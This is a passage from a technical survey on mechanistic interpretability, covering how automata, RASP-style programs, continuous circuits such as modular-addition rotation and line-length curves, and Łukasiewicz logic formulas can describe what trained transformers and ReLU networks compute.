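Many automata need even fewer layers. Krohn and Rhodes proved in 1965 that every DFA breaks down into simple components, such as a memory cell that can be overwritten or a counter that returns to zero after reaching a limit. If these two kinds of component are enough, the number of layers doesn't need to grow with the input length. Parity takes one layer, in which attention adds up the *a*'s and the MLP determines whether the total is even.

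An automaton can therefore be correct on every input without describing any intermediate step of the transformer. The one-layer solution counts the *a*'s and doesn't need the parity of any earlier part of the string. The two-state automaton never stores that count. L* can't detect the difference because it uses only the final answers.

Liu and colleagues then trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using strings of 100 symbols. For every automaton, the best run was more than 99 percent accurate on new strings from the same distribution. On parity, accuracy fell when the strings contained unusual numbers of *a*'s. We would expect this if the network counts the *a*'s and looks up whether the total is even, because rare totals seldom appear in training. An LSTM remained perfectly accurate on these strings. During training, the transformers received the correct state after every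 letter, while the BERT-type models received one label per string and had far fewer strings. This may be why only the BERT-type models failed on parity.

Li and colleagues found more direct evidence in the models that tracked rearranged objects. If a model worked like an automaton, each layer would add one more step, so a classifier reading layer *l* could identify the correct order only for about the first *l* positions, rather than the roughly 2ˡ expected if the model combined groups of steps. The results followed the exponential pattern, and interventions on the models also showed no sign of step-by-step updating.

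### Models that write down each state

A transformer that writes out intermediate results can work much more like an automaton. Zhang, Du and colleagues (*Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, 2025) trained small GPT-2-style models on automata with 60 states, having them write the current state after every input symbol. Each next state then depends only on one input symbol and the state just written.

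The researchers looked for the automaton among the neurons of the last MLP layers. The automaton has 60 symbols and 60 states, which gives 3,600 combinations of symbol and previous state, and 60 of these lead to each new state. Many neurons responded mainly to combinations that lead to one particular state, and in this way the researchers could assign 90 percent of the neurons in the last layer to a state. Combinations leading to the same state activated nearly identical sets of neurons, while those leading to different states activated sets with almost no overlap.

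The researchers also replaced written states with false ones. Replacing earlier states hardly changed accuracy, but replacing the most recent one cut it to 1.7 percent. An automaton would also get the next state wrong, because in these tasks a false state always leads to a false next state. But random guessing among 60 states would also give 1.7 percent. A better test would measure how often the model writes the state that follows from the false one.

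How closely the model matches an automaton also depends on sequence length. After training on sequences of up to 20 symbols, the model got 99 percent of 20-symbol sequences entirely right, but 24 percent of those with 24 symbols and none with 30. An automaton for the same task would make no errors at any of these lengths.

### State tracking in 2026

Current language models have the same weakness on much longer inputs. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts automata into four levels, using the components from Krohn and Rhodes's theorem, and illustrates each with a type of variable in a computer program:

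- a variable that never changes after its first value, as in "let x = 4"
- a variable that can be overwritten, as in "x = 2"
- a variable whose new value depends on its old one, as in "x = x + 5"
- variables that can exchange values, as in "(x, y) = (y, x)"

Parity belongs to the third level, because each *a* flips the state. The researchers tested Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and two versions of GPT-6. All four models did well on the first two levels. On the last two, their accuracy fell to chance once the inputs reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. A small automaton may therefore describe their answers well only on short inputs.

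The study also trained models with 275 million parameters on sequences of 8 to 256 updates. Transformers learned the first two levels at those lengths but made errors on longer sequences. They didn't fully learn the fourth level even at the training lengths. Models with Gated DeltaNet layers, a modern recurrent design, solved the first three levels perfectly on sequences of up to 64,000 updates. The best of these models began to fail on the fourth level at about ten times the training length.

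Recurrent layers also make it easier to look for states inside a network, because they have a memory that each new token updates. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) trained a related design, DeltaNet, on records of short Python sessions that rearranged variables, then rescaled the network's heads one at a time. Only rescaling head 3 affected how well the model tracked the variables, so an attempt to extract an automaton from this network could begin with that head's memory.

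## Transformers decompiled into RASP programs

RASP programs are better suited than automata to describing a transformer's steps, because their operations correspond to attention heads and MLPs. For several years, researchers could turn such programs into transformers but could not turn an ordinary trained transformer into a short program. Huang and colleagues did this in 2026 for small transformers that each do a single task.

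### From programs to weights

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, who had earlier extracted automata from recurrent networks, introduced RASP in 2021. In the original language, "select" compares every pair of positions and marks the pair true or false, "aggregate" averages a value over the marked positions, and another operation counts the marked positions. For example, a program can find how often the current letter occurs in a string by selecting all positions with the same letter and counting them.

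Later dialects differ mainly in their version of attention. B-RASP can't spread attention over an unlimited number of positions. C-RASP, the counting language equivalent to TL[#], can do so but gives every selected position the same weight.

In 2023, Lindner and colleagues released Tracr, a compiler that turns a RASP program into the weights of a transformer. Because the network's algorithm is known in advance, it is useful for testing interpretability methods. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) mentions two benchmark sets of 121 and 86 such programs. Also in 2023, Friedman, Wettig and Chen introduced Transformer Programs. They restricted a transformer during training so that its weights always corresponded to a valid program, with hard attention and variables that take values from a fixed list. Their method can't decompile a transformer trained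 without those restrictions.

Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a transformer to recover RASP programs from the weights Tracr compiles them into. For training data, they generated and compiled about 533,000 random programs of 5 to 12 lines. On 1,000 new programs, 26 percent of the decompiler's answers were identical to the original and 73 percent computed the same function. (The abstract gives more than 30 percent for identical programs, but in that test the decompiler was given the correct beginning of the program at every step.) Thurnherr and Riesen don't expect the decompiler to work on trained transformers as it stands, because compiled weights are mostly zeros while trained weights are dense and unstructured. The decompiler also had about a thousand times as many parameters as the networks it decompiled.

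### An exact translation

Huang and colleagues start from a trained transformer of GPT-2's design and first rewrite it without changing its behaviour. Their dialect, Decompiled RASP or D-RASP, has four main operations:

- **Select** gives every pair of positions a score, by multiplying a variable at one position, a matrix, and a variable at the other position.
- **Aggregate** adds the scores from one or more selects, applies the softmax and computes the weighted average of a variable.
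- **Element-wise operations** apply any function to the variables at each position separately.
- **Project** multiplies a variable by a matrix to get a score for each possible output.

Every program begins with two variables, "token" and "pos". At each position, each is a list of zeros with a single 1. If the alphabet is *a*, *b*, *c*, then "token" is (0, 1, 0) wherever the letter is a *b*.

The transformer's starting vector is E·token + P·pos, where E and P are its embedding matrices. An attention head multiplies the vectors at two positions by its query and key matrices, which we can combine into one matrix M. If *t* and *p* stand for "token" and "pos", the score for positions *i* and *j* splits into four terms:

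sᵢⱼ = tᵢᵀ(EᵀME)tⱼ + tᵢᵀ(EᵀMP)pⱼ + pᵢᵀ(PᵀME)tⱼ + pᵢᵀ(PᵀMP)pⱼ

Each term becomes one select. The matrix EᵀME has one row and one column per token, and each entry is the score added when one token attends to another. Friedman and colleagues similarly expanded GPT-2's attention scores over pairs of autoencoder features. Here the features are the tokens and positions themselves, so there is no autoencoder error.

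The width of the residual stream no longer affects readability, because the size of these matrices depends only on the number of tokens and positions. The translations into logic needed separate formulas for every dimension.

Layer normalisation complicates the translation. It subtracts the mean from each vector and divides by the vector's standard deviation. The standard deviation depends on everything that earlier components added, so their contributions no longer separate into independent terms. Huang and colleagues replace the standard deviation with a learned constant, which makes the operation linear. They prove that if this replacement leaves the network's outputs unchanged, the transformer has a D-RASP program with exactly the same outputs. The residual stream at every layer is also a linear function of the program's variables, so the program faithfully describes the network's intermediate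 steps as well as its outputs.

The program's size is a problem because every path through the network gets its own variable. With four heads per layer, each head produces an averaged copy of every existing variable, so 2 variables become 10. If the MLP gets a separate function for each variable, the 10 become 20. Every further layer multiplies the number by ten, so there are 20,000 after four layers. The number of lines grows even faster because selects work on pairs of variables. A one-layer transformer with four heads translates into 56 lines and a four-layer one into 16,201,616, of which 16 million are selects in the last layer. By the same formula, GPT-2 small, with 12 layers of 12 heads, would need more than 10³² lines.

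### From sixteen million lines to three

The next step removes every part of the program that the network can do without. Huang and colleagues put a gate on each connection. Training closes as many gates as possible while keeping the output probabilities close to the original. A closed gate replaces the value on a connection with a learned constant, so the connection no longer carries information about the input.

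The method prunes in stages, so it never has to write out all 16 million lines. It first prunes connections between whole components, then expands only the surviving connections into separate paths and prunes again. Next, it expands the remaining attention scores into pairs of variables and prunes a third time. Along the way, it tries to replace each MLP with a sum of newly trained functions that take one variable each. This usually works, and 88 percent of the element-wise operations in the final programs have a single input.

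Finally, they try to replace the remaining matrices and functions with named primitives from a library. For example, the primitive "key = query" is a matrix with large numbers on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. When no primitive fits a matrix, further training pushes its entries towards zero and then towards whole numbers. This training uses the loss for the original task, so it rewards correct answers over agreement with the network. The difference is small for networks that are nearly always right, but the training could remove a flawed network's mistakes from its description.

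The clearest success is the task of finding the most frequent letter in a string. The one-layer and four-layer transformers with the line counts above both reduce to an equivalent three-line program, here in simplified notation:

counts = aggregate(uniform, token)

scores = project(counts, identity)

prediction = softmax(scores)

With one marker at each end, *banana* takes up eight positions, and attention spreads evenly over them. The average of "token" is then 3/8 for *a*, 2/8 for *n* and 1/8 for *b*, so *a* gets the highest score. The second line ignores the markers.

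The program for majority is the same, but with two letters instead of 26. It matched its network on every sampled input. Unlike the Horn rules and propositional formulas for majority, it contains nothing that depends on the length of the string.

### Brackets and copying

For brackets nested up to four deep, the network has to output the set of symbols that may come next at every position. The decompiled program has four lines:

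shares = aggregate(uniform, token)

allowed = element-wise(shares)

scores = project(allowed, identity)

prediction = sigmoid(scores)

The sigmoid function turns each score into a separate yes-or-no answer. After "((()", the input contains three opening brackets, one closing bracket and one start marker, so their shares are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. Because the start marker occurs exactly once, its share can serve as the unit for counting. The element-wise function then follows three rules:

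- An opening bracket may follow if the difference between the two bracket shares is less than four times the marker's share. Here, 2/5 is less than 4/5.
- A closing bracket may follow if there are more opening than closing brackets.
- The string may end if the two shares are equal.

These rules don't appear in the extracted program, however. No primitive matched the function in the second line, so Huang and colleagues inferred the rules by feeding the function sample inputs and looking at the outputs. Across all the programs they print, primitives replaced only 34 percent of the selects, 30 percent of the projections and 19 percent of the element-wise operations. The rest are matrices and functions that a person still has to interpret.

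The program also doesn't fully check whether brackets are balanced. After ")(", the shares are equal, so its rules allow the string to end even though it isn't balanced. This mistake can't show up in the tests because every test string is valid. To learn how the network treats invalid strings, we would have to run it on some.

For copying a list of numbers without repeats, the program contains the induction circuit:

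previous = aggregate(select(key position = query position − 1), token)

next = aggregate(select(key's previous = query's token), token)

prediction = softmax(project(next, identity) + bias)

Suppose the list is 14, 23, 6, 9 and the network has just written 14. The first line has recorded at the position of 23 that the number before it was 14. The second line looks for a position with that record and retrieves 23. The bias makes the network stop when nothing else has a high score. Apart from some special handling of the markers, both selects use primitives, so a reader can follow the program without inspecting a matrix. The program matched the network on 94 percent of inputs.

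A readable program can still describe only an approximate method. To sort a list, one network gives the most attention to numbers slightly larger than the current number, and an element-wise function then picks the strongest candidate. The decompiled program sorted 90 percent of the lists correctly and matched the network's output on 90 percent.

### Which transformers could be decompiled

Huang and colleagues trained transformers with up to four layers on 11 algorithmic tasks and 17 formal languages. The training strings had at most 50 symbols, and the test strings had up to 150. For each task, they kept the network that did best on long strings, pruned it to various degrees, and accepted the shortest program that matched it on at least 90 percent of inputs.

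This threshold is strict for copying, where one wrong position makes the whole input a mismatch, but lenient for majority, where each input has only one answer and guessing is right half the time. They applied the threshold before the final replacement by primitives, and that replacement lowered the match for two of the printed programs to 80 and 86 percent. However, the average match still rose over the whole procedure, from 93 to 95 percent.

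Eight of the 11 algorithmic tasks had a network that still worked on strings of 101 to 150 symbols, and all eight could be decompiled. The networks for the other three tasks (parity, binary addition and copying strings with repeated symbols) could not be decompiled. Of the 17 networks for formal languages, 14 worked on long strings, and nine of those could be decompiled. The three that failed on long strings could not be decompiled.

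The appendix includes both of our test tasks and some close relatives. Accuracies are in percent:

| Task | Up to 50 | 51–100 | 101–150 | Decompiled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 100 | 100 | 100 | yes |
| Parity | 93.9 | 67.5 | 63.2 | no |
| Even number of *a*'s, in strings of only *a*'s | 100 | 100 | 100 | yes |
| Even length and even number of 1s | 98.9 | 70.5 | 21.6 | no |
| Brackets up to three deep | 100 | 100 | 100 | no |
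| Brackets up to four deep | 100 | 100 | 98.3 | yes |

The program in the third row doesn't solve parity, although it appears to. In a string of only *a*'s, the number of *a*'s equals the length, so the network never has to count letters. The program retrieves the position of the start marker, compares it with the current position, and then uses an element-wise function to allow the string to end at every second position. If *b*'s were mixed in, it would be wrong whenever their number was odd. It also depends on "pos", which has one entry for each position up to the network's maximum length, so it doesn't cover strings of every length.

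D-RASP can express parity in as few lines as the bracket program. As in the one-layer solution of Liu and colleagues, attention counts the *a*'s and an element-wise function tests whether the total is even. Here, the unit for counting is the start marker's share of attention. For strings of up to 150 letters, the element-wise function has to switch between yes and no up to 150 times, whereas the bracket program's function makes only a few comparisons. Line count is therefore a poor measure of a program's simplicity unless we also consider how complex its functions are.

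Rounding rules out this program. Huang and colleagues prove that D-RASP can express exactly what C-RASP can if D-RASP programs omit "pos", round the results of every aggregate and element-wise operation to a fixed precision, and use only matrices whose entries become fractions or zero inside the softmax. C-RASP can express majority but not parity.

### Does failure mean there is no short program?

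Huang and colleagues think the pattern supports the conjecture that transformers generalise to longer inputs when they implement a short RASP program. On this view, decompilation failed on the parity network because the network contains no such program. The failures are harder to interpret than the successes, which are good evidence because anyone can run a decompiled program and compare it with its network.

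In the appendix, a network counts as decompilable mainly if its layer normalisation can be made linear while at least 90 percent of its answers stay the same. A "no" in the table therefore means that the network depends on dividing by the standard deviation, which D-RASP's translation leaves out. Such a network might still follow a simple algorithm. The network for brackets up to three deep was perfect at every tested length but failed this test, although networks for depths two, four and twelve were decompiled. A short program for depth three exists, because we can replace the 4 in the depth-four rules with a 3. The network may use some other method, but we can't infer that from the failed decompilation.

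The match between decompiling and generalising also weakens when the random seed changes. For each of the eight successful algorithmic tasks, Huang and colleagues trained ten networks with different seeds:

| Task | Worked on long strings | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent letter | 10 | 10 |
| Majority | 10 | 10 |
| Sorting | 10 | 10 |
| Copying without repeats | 7 | 7 |
| Copying backwards | 8 | 9 |
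| Copying without repeated pairs | 10 | 7 |
| Counting up between two numbers | 1 | 1 |
| Three interleaved majority tasks | 0 | 2 |

Networks that passed the test on long strings were clearly more likely to be decompiled, but at least three must have passed without being decompiled, and at least three others must have been decompiled without passing.

Decompilation may fail partly because programs have to reproduce whatever a network does on long inputs, including its errors. Huang and colleagues tested this with six networks that were almost perfect up to length 50 but did badly on the longest strings. When they compared outputs only up to length 50, three could be decompiled. For the other three, making layer normalisation linear still eliminated nearly all agreement. They point out that a program that matches a network only on short strings can't explain why the network fails on long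 ones.

They also answer the objection about layer normalisation. Other researchers have removed it from trained language models with little loss of performance, and the small networks that work on long strings usually tolerate its removal. When they kept it and pruned the networks that had failed the test, most still needed many connections. In five languages, the networks generalised but couldn't be decompiled. For one of these, this was expected in theory because C-RASP can't define the language. They accept that their method can miss a short program if layer normalisation matters or an MLP can't be split. They describe this as uncommon, though it could account for any of the other four.

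### What a program adds to a circuit

The pruning method comes from research on circuits, and its first stage produces an ordinary circuit. A program also specifies what each component computes from its inputs, which the gates that Chen and colleagues found in GPT-2 don't show.

Circuits are also often specific to particular prompts. When a network copies a list, the next number to output may be anywhere in the list. A circuit drawn position by position therefore needs a connection from every position to the output, and a longer list needs a larger circuit. In the program, a single select with the condition "key's previous = query's token" replaces all these connections.

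This abstraction can hide where a computation takes place. The ten networks for the most frequent letter task had seven different pruned circuits but all produced the same program, because the program doesn't depend on which head computes the average. This helps readers who want to understand the algorithm, but anyone who wants to change the network still has to know which head to change, so the printed programs label their operations with layers and heads.

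These labels would also let researchers test a program part by part in the intact network, which match accuracy doesn't do.

### Transformers designed for extraction

Changing the transformer is one way to avoid the difficulties with layer normalisation and dense vectors. In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) follow the approach of Transformer Programs but use ordinary numbers instead of values from a fixed list. In their Discrete Transformer, the residual stream is a list of separate numbers, and each component appends its result instead of adding it to the others. Each attention head copies one number from one position, and each small MLP combines two numbers. The choices of which numbers to copy and combine, and which positions to copy from, gradually become all-or-nothing during training.

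Extraction then has two parts. For each head, Zhang and colleagues test whether it always looks back a fixed distance or always picks the largest or smallest value in a recent window. For each MLP, a search program looks for a short arithmetic formula that fits its inputs and outputs. In a network trained to output 1 when exactly one of the last two bits is 1, this produced

output = current + previous − 2 × current × previous

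The formula gives 0 for two equal bits and 1 for two different ones, so it is exactly right.

Programs extracted in this way had an accuracy of 1.00 on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers. MIPS, which turned recurrent networks into Python, had reached that accuracy on 21 of the same tasks. Unlike MIPS, the new method also handled five tasks with continuous values, such as a moving average. The choice of tasks favours both methods, because Zhang and colleagues left out tasks whose rule can't be written with their arithmetic operations, such as recognising palindromes.

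Parity is among the 20 successes, but this version is much easier than the one on which D-RASP failed. The sequences had only ten elements, and in tasks that require a running state, the network received its earlier outputs as input. It only had to combine the previous answer with the current bit, which the formula above already does. Each head copies just one value, so without those outputs, combining information from a long string may take more layers as the string grows, a limit Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. In a separate test, they restored ordinary averaging attention and recovered a program for the mean of all the numbers so far. With that operation, majority would only require checking whether the mean is above one half.

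The restrictions also let researchers steer which algorithm the network learns. When trained to output the larger of the last two numbers, the network normally computed it in an MLP. In a network without MLPs, an attention head learned to copy the larger number instead. But training may not find a suitable program even when one exists. Checking whether an odd number of the last three bits are 1 takes only two applications of the two-bit formula, but a two-layer network with two-input MLPs failed to learn this task. It succeeded once each MLP could take three inputs.

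### Programs for language models

Huang and colleagues haven't applied their method to a language model. They think a whole language model is unlikely to have a short RASP program, because its training data are so varied, but they suggest that it may contain short programs for particular tasks. Their main example is induction heads in real language models. Vocabulary size is another obstacle, since GPT-2 has roughly 50,000 tokens and a single matrix that compares tokens with tokens would have about 2.5 billion entries. Current models also encode positions differently from the models Huang and colleagues decompiled.

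Hayes and colleagues avoid these problems by describing only attention patterns and by guessing the programs instead of deriving them from the weights. They spent about $150 to have Claude Sonnet 4 write a Python program for each of the 1,664 attention heads in four models, including Llama-3B. The programs fitted larger models better. They averaged 79 percent for Llama-3B, compared with 61 or 69 percent for GPT-2 small on the same overlap measure.

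For 96 percent of heads in GPT-2 small, the best program was one written for a different head. Choosing from the whole collection raised the average overlap from 46 to 61 percent. In TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, the same was true of nearly all heads, and the average rose from 28 to 67 percent. Each program is therefore better understood as the closest fit from a catalogue of common patterns than as a reconstruction of one head's algorithm.

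The choice of program still matters. When Hayes and colleagues replaced heads with programs from the wrong category, perplexity rose by more than 1,000 percent before a tenth of the heads had been replaced. Deleting the same heads did less damage. In TinyLlama, however, the right programs were no better than deletion until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced. The researchers inserted the best-fitting programs first, and the heads those programs describe probably contribute little, as in GPT-2 small.

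These programs also take only the text as input, whereas a head in a later layer works from vectors that earlier layers computed. A program that tracks grammar has to use a separate language-processing library to identify the parts of a sentence. The program can predict where the head attends without showing how the model found the grammatical structure.

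## Circuits that compute with continuous quantities

A variable in a D-RASP program can hold a fraction, such as a letter's share of the attention. Horn clauses, propositional formulas and automata use only yes-or-no values or a finite list of states. But some circuits in language models are easiest to describe with angles and curves. Discrete languages can usually describe what such a circuit outputs, but it is difficult to describe in them how the circuit computes it.

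### Addition by rotation

Adding digits modulo 10 means keeping only the last digit of the sum. We can do this by turning the hand of a clock with ten marks, spaced 36° apart. The digit 3 is at 108° and 4 is at 144°, and these angles add up to 252°, which is the position of 7. For 8 + 7, the angles add up to 540°, or one full turn plus 180°, which is the position of 5.

A network can store an angle as its cosine and sine. Then 3 becomes (−0.31, 0.95) and 4 becomes (−0.81, 0.59), and two standard identities give the sum:

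cos 252° = cos 108° cos 144° − sin 108° sin 144° = 0.25 − 0.56 = −0.31

sin 252° = sin 108° cos 144° + cos 108° sin 144° = −0.77 − 0.18 = −0.95

The network can read off the answer by scoring each digit by the cosine of the angle between that digit's mark and the result. The digit 7 scores 1, its neighbours 6 and 8 score 0.81, and the opposite digit, 2, scores −1.

Researchers first found this method in one-layer transformers trained only on modular addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, trace it to 2023 work by Nanda and colleagues. Zhong and colleagues later named it the Clock and found that some transformers use a different method, the Pizza.

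Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for the Clock in three older open models trained on ordinary text. When adding two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J got 80.5 percent of the sums right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2 percent and Llama3.1-8B got 98.0 percent. To see how GPT-J represents numbers, the researchers recorded its residual stream vector after the first layer for every number from 0 to 360. A Fourier transform, which splits a sequence into repeating waves, showed peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10. From 0 to 99, the vectors also moved roughly along a straight line as the number grew.

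They therefore modelled a number as a position on four circles, with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, plus a position on a line. They call the whole structure a helix, although a helix is strictly one circle plus a line. Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on the circle with period 100, so a little noise could confuse them, but they are on opposite sides of the circle with period 2. All four circles repeat after 100, so 7 and 107 differ only in their position on the line.

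To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, the researchers ran it on a sum with the wrong first number and replaced that number's vector with a reconstruction of the right one. The table shows how far this raised the score of the right answer, at the best layer for each method. The general-purpose summary is a principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the vectors vary most:

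| Replacement vector | Addition | Whole-number division by 5 | Multiplication by 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The real one | 8.34 | 5.48 | 7.86 |
| Four circles and a line | 7.21 | 4.55 | 5.16 |
| Four circles only | 6.83 | 4.25 | 4.85 |
| General-purpose summary | 6.13 | 5.24 | 6.65 |
| Polynomial | 3.09 | 4.55 | 4.84 |

For addition, the helix came closest to the real vector. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no such effect. Removing the helix directions did about as much damage as removing the whole vector. For division and multiplication, the general-purpose summary did better than the helix, so the vectors probably contain other structure that those tasks use.

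Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, then copy both helices to the last position in the prompt. There, the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 produce a helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. However, Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the two helices. They suspect that the MLPs use identities like the ones above, but the experiments support the helices more strongly than the rotation. They also cite Nikankin and colleagues, who argue that language models do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics rather than a single algorithm.

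### What a truth table keeps and loses

A truth table for addition modulo 10 has 100 rows, each with the right answer. A table for adding two numbers from 0 to 99 has 10,000 rows, but a Boolean circuit that adds seven-bit numbers needs only about 32 gates. A discrete language can therefore state the input-output function, at least when the inputs are bounded. The small circuit describes correct addition, but GPT-J gets almost a fifth of the sums wrong, so a table that is faithful to GPT-J must also include its mistakes.

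The table leaves out the values between its rows. Suppose a researcher sets the first angle to 126°, halfway between 3 and 4, and leaves the second at 144°. The Clock predicts a result of 270°, with 7 and 8 tied for the highest score. The table has no row for 3.5, so it makes no prediction. It also treats 6 and 2 as equally wrong answers to 3 + 4, although a noisy clock would produce 6 far more often. The same table fits the Clock, the Pizza and a network that has memorised all 100 answers.

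We could describe the rotation in propositional logic by rounding each cosine and sine to 16 bits. But multiplying two 16-bit numbers by long multiplication takes more than a thousand gates, and the rotation needs four multiplications. Few readers would recognise a rotation in the resulting circuit. Coarser rounding shortens the description, but with only ten positions on the circle, the description is just the truth table again. Discrete languages can describe this mechanism only by discretising it, and the versions short enough to read no longer show the geometry.

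### Counting characters along a curve

Rotation also appears outside arithmetic problems. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), first published by Anthropic in October 2025, examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model has to work out whether the next word fits on the line, although it receives tokens and no character counts. On prose wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters, the model predicted the line breaks with high probability by the third line.

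The researchers first tried probing and patching but made little progress, partly because they didn't know which quantities to look for. They then found ten features for position in the line with a sparse dictionary, similar to the autoencoders used on GPT-2. Each feature is active over a range, such as 35 to 55 characters or 45 to 65. They also averaged the residual stream separately for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95 percent of their variation.

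Two interventions confirmed that the model uses this curve. Deleting the six dimensions that contain it seriously harmed the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. The researchers also took a prompt whose last line had 42 characters and, in those six dimensions only, replaced the average vector for 42 with the average for other counts. This changed whether the model broke the line.

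The model represents the width of the previous line on a second curve, stored at the line-break token. One attention head rotates the two curves so that each character count lines up with a slightly larger width, which makes the head attend to the line break when the current line is nearly full. A single linear map does this for every width, while a list of rules about exact values would have to cover 150 × 150 = 22,500 combinations of count and width. Other heads rotate the curves by different amounts, and together the heads estimate how many characters remain in the line.

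Gurnee and colleagues regard the ten features and the curve as two descriptions of the same object. The features can reconstruct the curve closely, but only if we keep their strengths. If one to three neighbouring features are active at a time, recording only which ones are on gives at most 27 patterns for 150 counts. The network may not represent every count precisely anyway, since classifiers trained to read the count were typically off by five characters. Even with strengths included, a list of interactions between features splits one rotation into many separate facts. Gurnee and colleagues call this fragmentation a "complexity tax".

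They also used their account to make the model fail. They noticed that some of the counting heads respond to "@@", which marks positions in records of code changes. When they inserted it into the prompt without changing the line's length, the heads attended to it and the model no longer predicted the line break. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect.

Drawing the curve was possible because the researchers knew which variable to plot. For concepts without an obvious scale, they have no comparable method.

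### A probability in place of a state

A finite automaton is always in exactly one state, but a good predictor often can't determine which state a process is in. Suppose a hidden switch is in position A or B, stays there with probability 0.9 at each step, and shows the matching letter, *a* or *b*, with probability 0.8. Starting from even odds, one *a* raises the probability of A to 0.8. A second *a* raises it to about 0.92, while a *b* lowers it to about 0.42. Different histories generally lead to different probabilities, so a finite list of states can only approximate them.

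*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) tested whether transformers keep track of such probabilities. For a process with three hidden states, the three probabilities add up to one, so each set of beliefs is a point in a triangle. Theory predicts that the points reached by all possible histories form a fractal. The researchers found a two-dimensional projection of the final residual stream that closely matched this fractal.

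A projection alone can't show that the network uses these probabilities, but the result does suggest a risk in extracting automata from such networks. The clustering that X applied to small transformers assigns each vector to one of four groups, so it would erase the difference between 80 percent and 92 percent confidence in a prediction.

### Truth values between 0 and 1

Some logics allow degrees of truth, which lets them describe continuous values without rounding. In Łukasiewicz logic, named after the logician Jan Łukasiewicz, a truth value can be any number from 0 to 1, and the basic operations are arithmetic:

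- **not:** ¬x = 1 − x
- **or:** x ⊕ y = x + y, capped at 1
- **and:** x ⊙ y = x + y − 1, or 0 if that is negative

On inputs of exactly 0 or 1, these behave as the ordinary connectives. Between those values, ⊕ adds its inputs as long as the total stays below 1. Within that limit, it can express the ADDER gates that propositional logic could not express directly.

Robert McNaughton proved in 1951 that these formulas express exactly the continuous functions with values from 0 to 1 that consist of finitely many linear pieces with whole-number coefficients. ReLU networks also compute functions made of linear pieces. Zhang and Bölcskei (2024), in *Extracting Formulae in Many-Valued Logic from Deep Neural Networks*, use this to translate ReLU networks with whole-number weights exactly into these formulas. They split each neuron into neurons with outputs between 0 and 1, write a formula for each,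 and substitute the formulas into one another layer by layer.

Majority over three letters needs one such neuron, which computes x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 1 and cuts the result off at 0 and 1. Their method gives

((x₂ ⊙ x₃) ⊕ x₁) ⊙ (x₂ ⊕ x₃)

If all three inputs are 0.6, the neuron and the formula both give 0.8. But for 21 letters, the same procedure turns one neuron into a formula with 705,431 occurrences of variables. Parity can be built from the formula (x₁ ⊕ x₂) ⊙ ¬(x₁ ⊙ x₂), which is true when exactly one of two letters is an *a*. Nesting this formula tests longer strings for an odd number of *a*'s, and negating the whole formula gives parity. As in propositional logic, each formula works for only one string length.

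The extracted formula depends on how the network is built as well as on what it computes. Zhang and Bölcskei compared deep and shallow networks that compute the same zigzag function, whose number of linear pieces doubles with each step. After *s* steps, the deep network's formula has length 4ˢ, while the shallow network's grows doubly exponentially. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) shows that the logic's axioms are enough to relate all networks with integer weights that compute the same function.

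### Exact formulas for ordinary weights

Trained networks rarely have whole-number weights. In *Neural networks as fuzzy logic formulas*, Heiman, Kuusisto and Turunen (2026) extend Łukasiewicz logic with a constant for every fraction between 0 and 1. They prove that this logic has the same expressive power as ReLU networks with fractional weights, once a linear map brings all the network's values into the range from 0 to 1. Under that map, Łukasiewicz logic without the added constants can't add two variables.

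Rotation requires a more expressive logic because it multiplies one variable by another, so the result isn't piecewise linear. Heiman and colleagues also study a logic with a multiplication connective, which can express any polynomial with fractional coefficients. Given the cosines and sines as inputs, that logic can express the Clock's central step exactly, up to the same rescaling.

Preto and Finger (2026), in *A polynomial-size logical twin for neural networks*, keep plain Łukasiewicz logic and add helper variables with side conditions. For example, requiring Z to equal ¬(Z ⊕ Z) forces Z to be ⅓. They also give each neuron's output its own helper variable, so later formulas can refer to the output without copying its whole formula. As a result, the size of the description grows only polynomially with the size of the network. The translation took less than five seconds on average for networks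 with 500 neurons.

In principle, such a description is exact on every input and follows the network neuron by neuron. But Preto and Finger's program approximates the weights by fractions of limited size, so its formulas describe a slightly altered network. They tested the program on untrained networks with random weights.

These formulas are hard to read. Heiman and colleagues print one for a network of three neurons, and it fills two lines even with abbreviations for the rescaled sums and products. Their rescaling also maps an activation of 0 to a truth value of ½, so an inactive neuron counts as half true. Preto and Finger acknowledge that large formulas may not be interpretable and see a more immediate use in formal verification. Someone reading such a formula for GPT-J's addition would still have to work out that the model represents numbers on circles.

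These exact translations also don't cover transformers, because softmax, layer normalisation and the smooth nonlinearities in many MLPs aren't piecewise linear. Preto and Finger suggest approximate formulas for such networks.

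## Checking a description against its network

Most of the descriptions so far passed a test that compared their outputs with the network's on sample inputs. Huang and colleagues, for example, required their programs to reach a 90 percent match. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) set a stricter standard in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* by comparing every step of a description with the corresponding step of the network. They tested this approach on a transformer that solves a logic problem.

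### A transformer that solves 2-SAT

The 2-SAT problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a formula such as "(x₀ or x₁) and (x₁ or not x₂)", in which every clause joins two variables or negated variables. The researchers trained a two-layer transformer on 1.2 million random formulas, half of them satisfiable, with ten clauses and up to five variables. The network's input is the formula followed by a colon, and it then predicts "s" for satisfiable or "u" for unsatisfiable.

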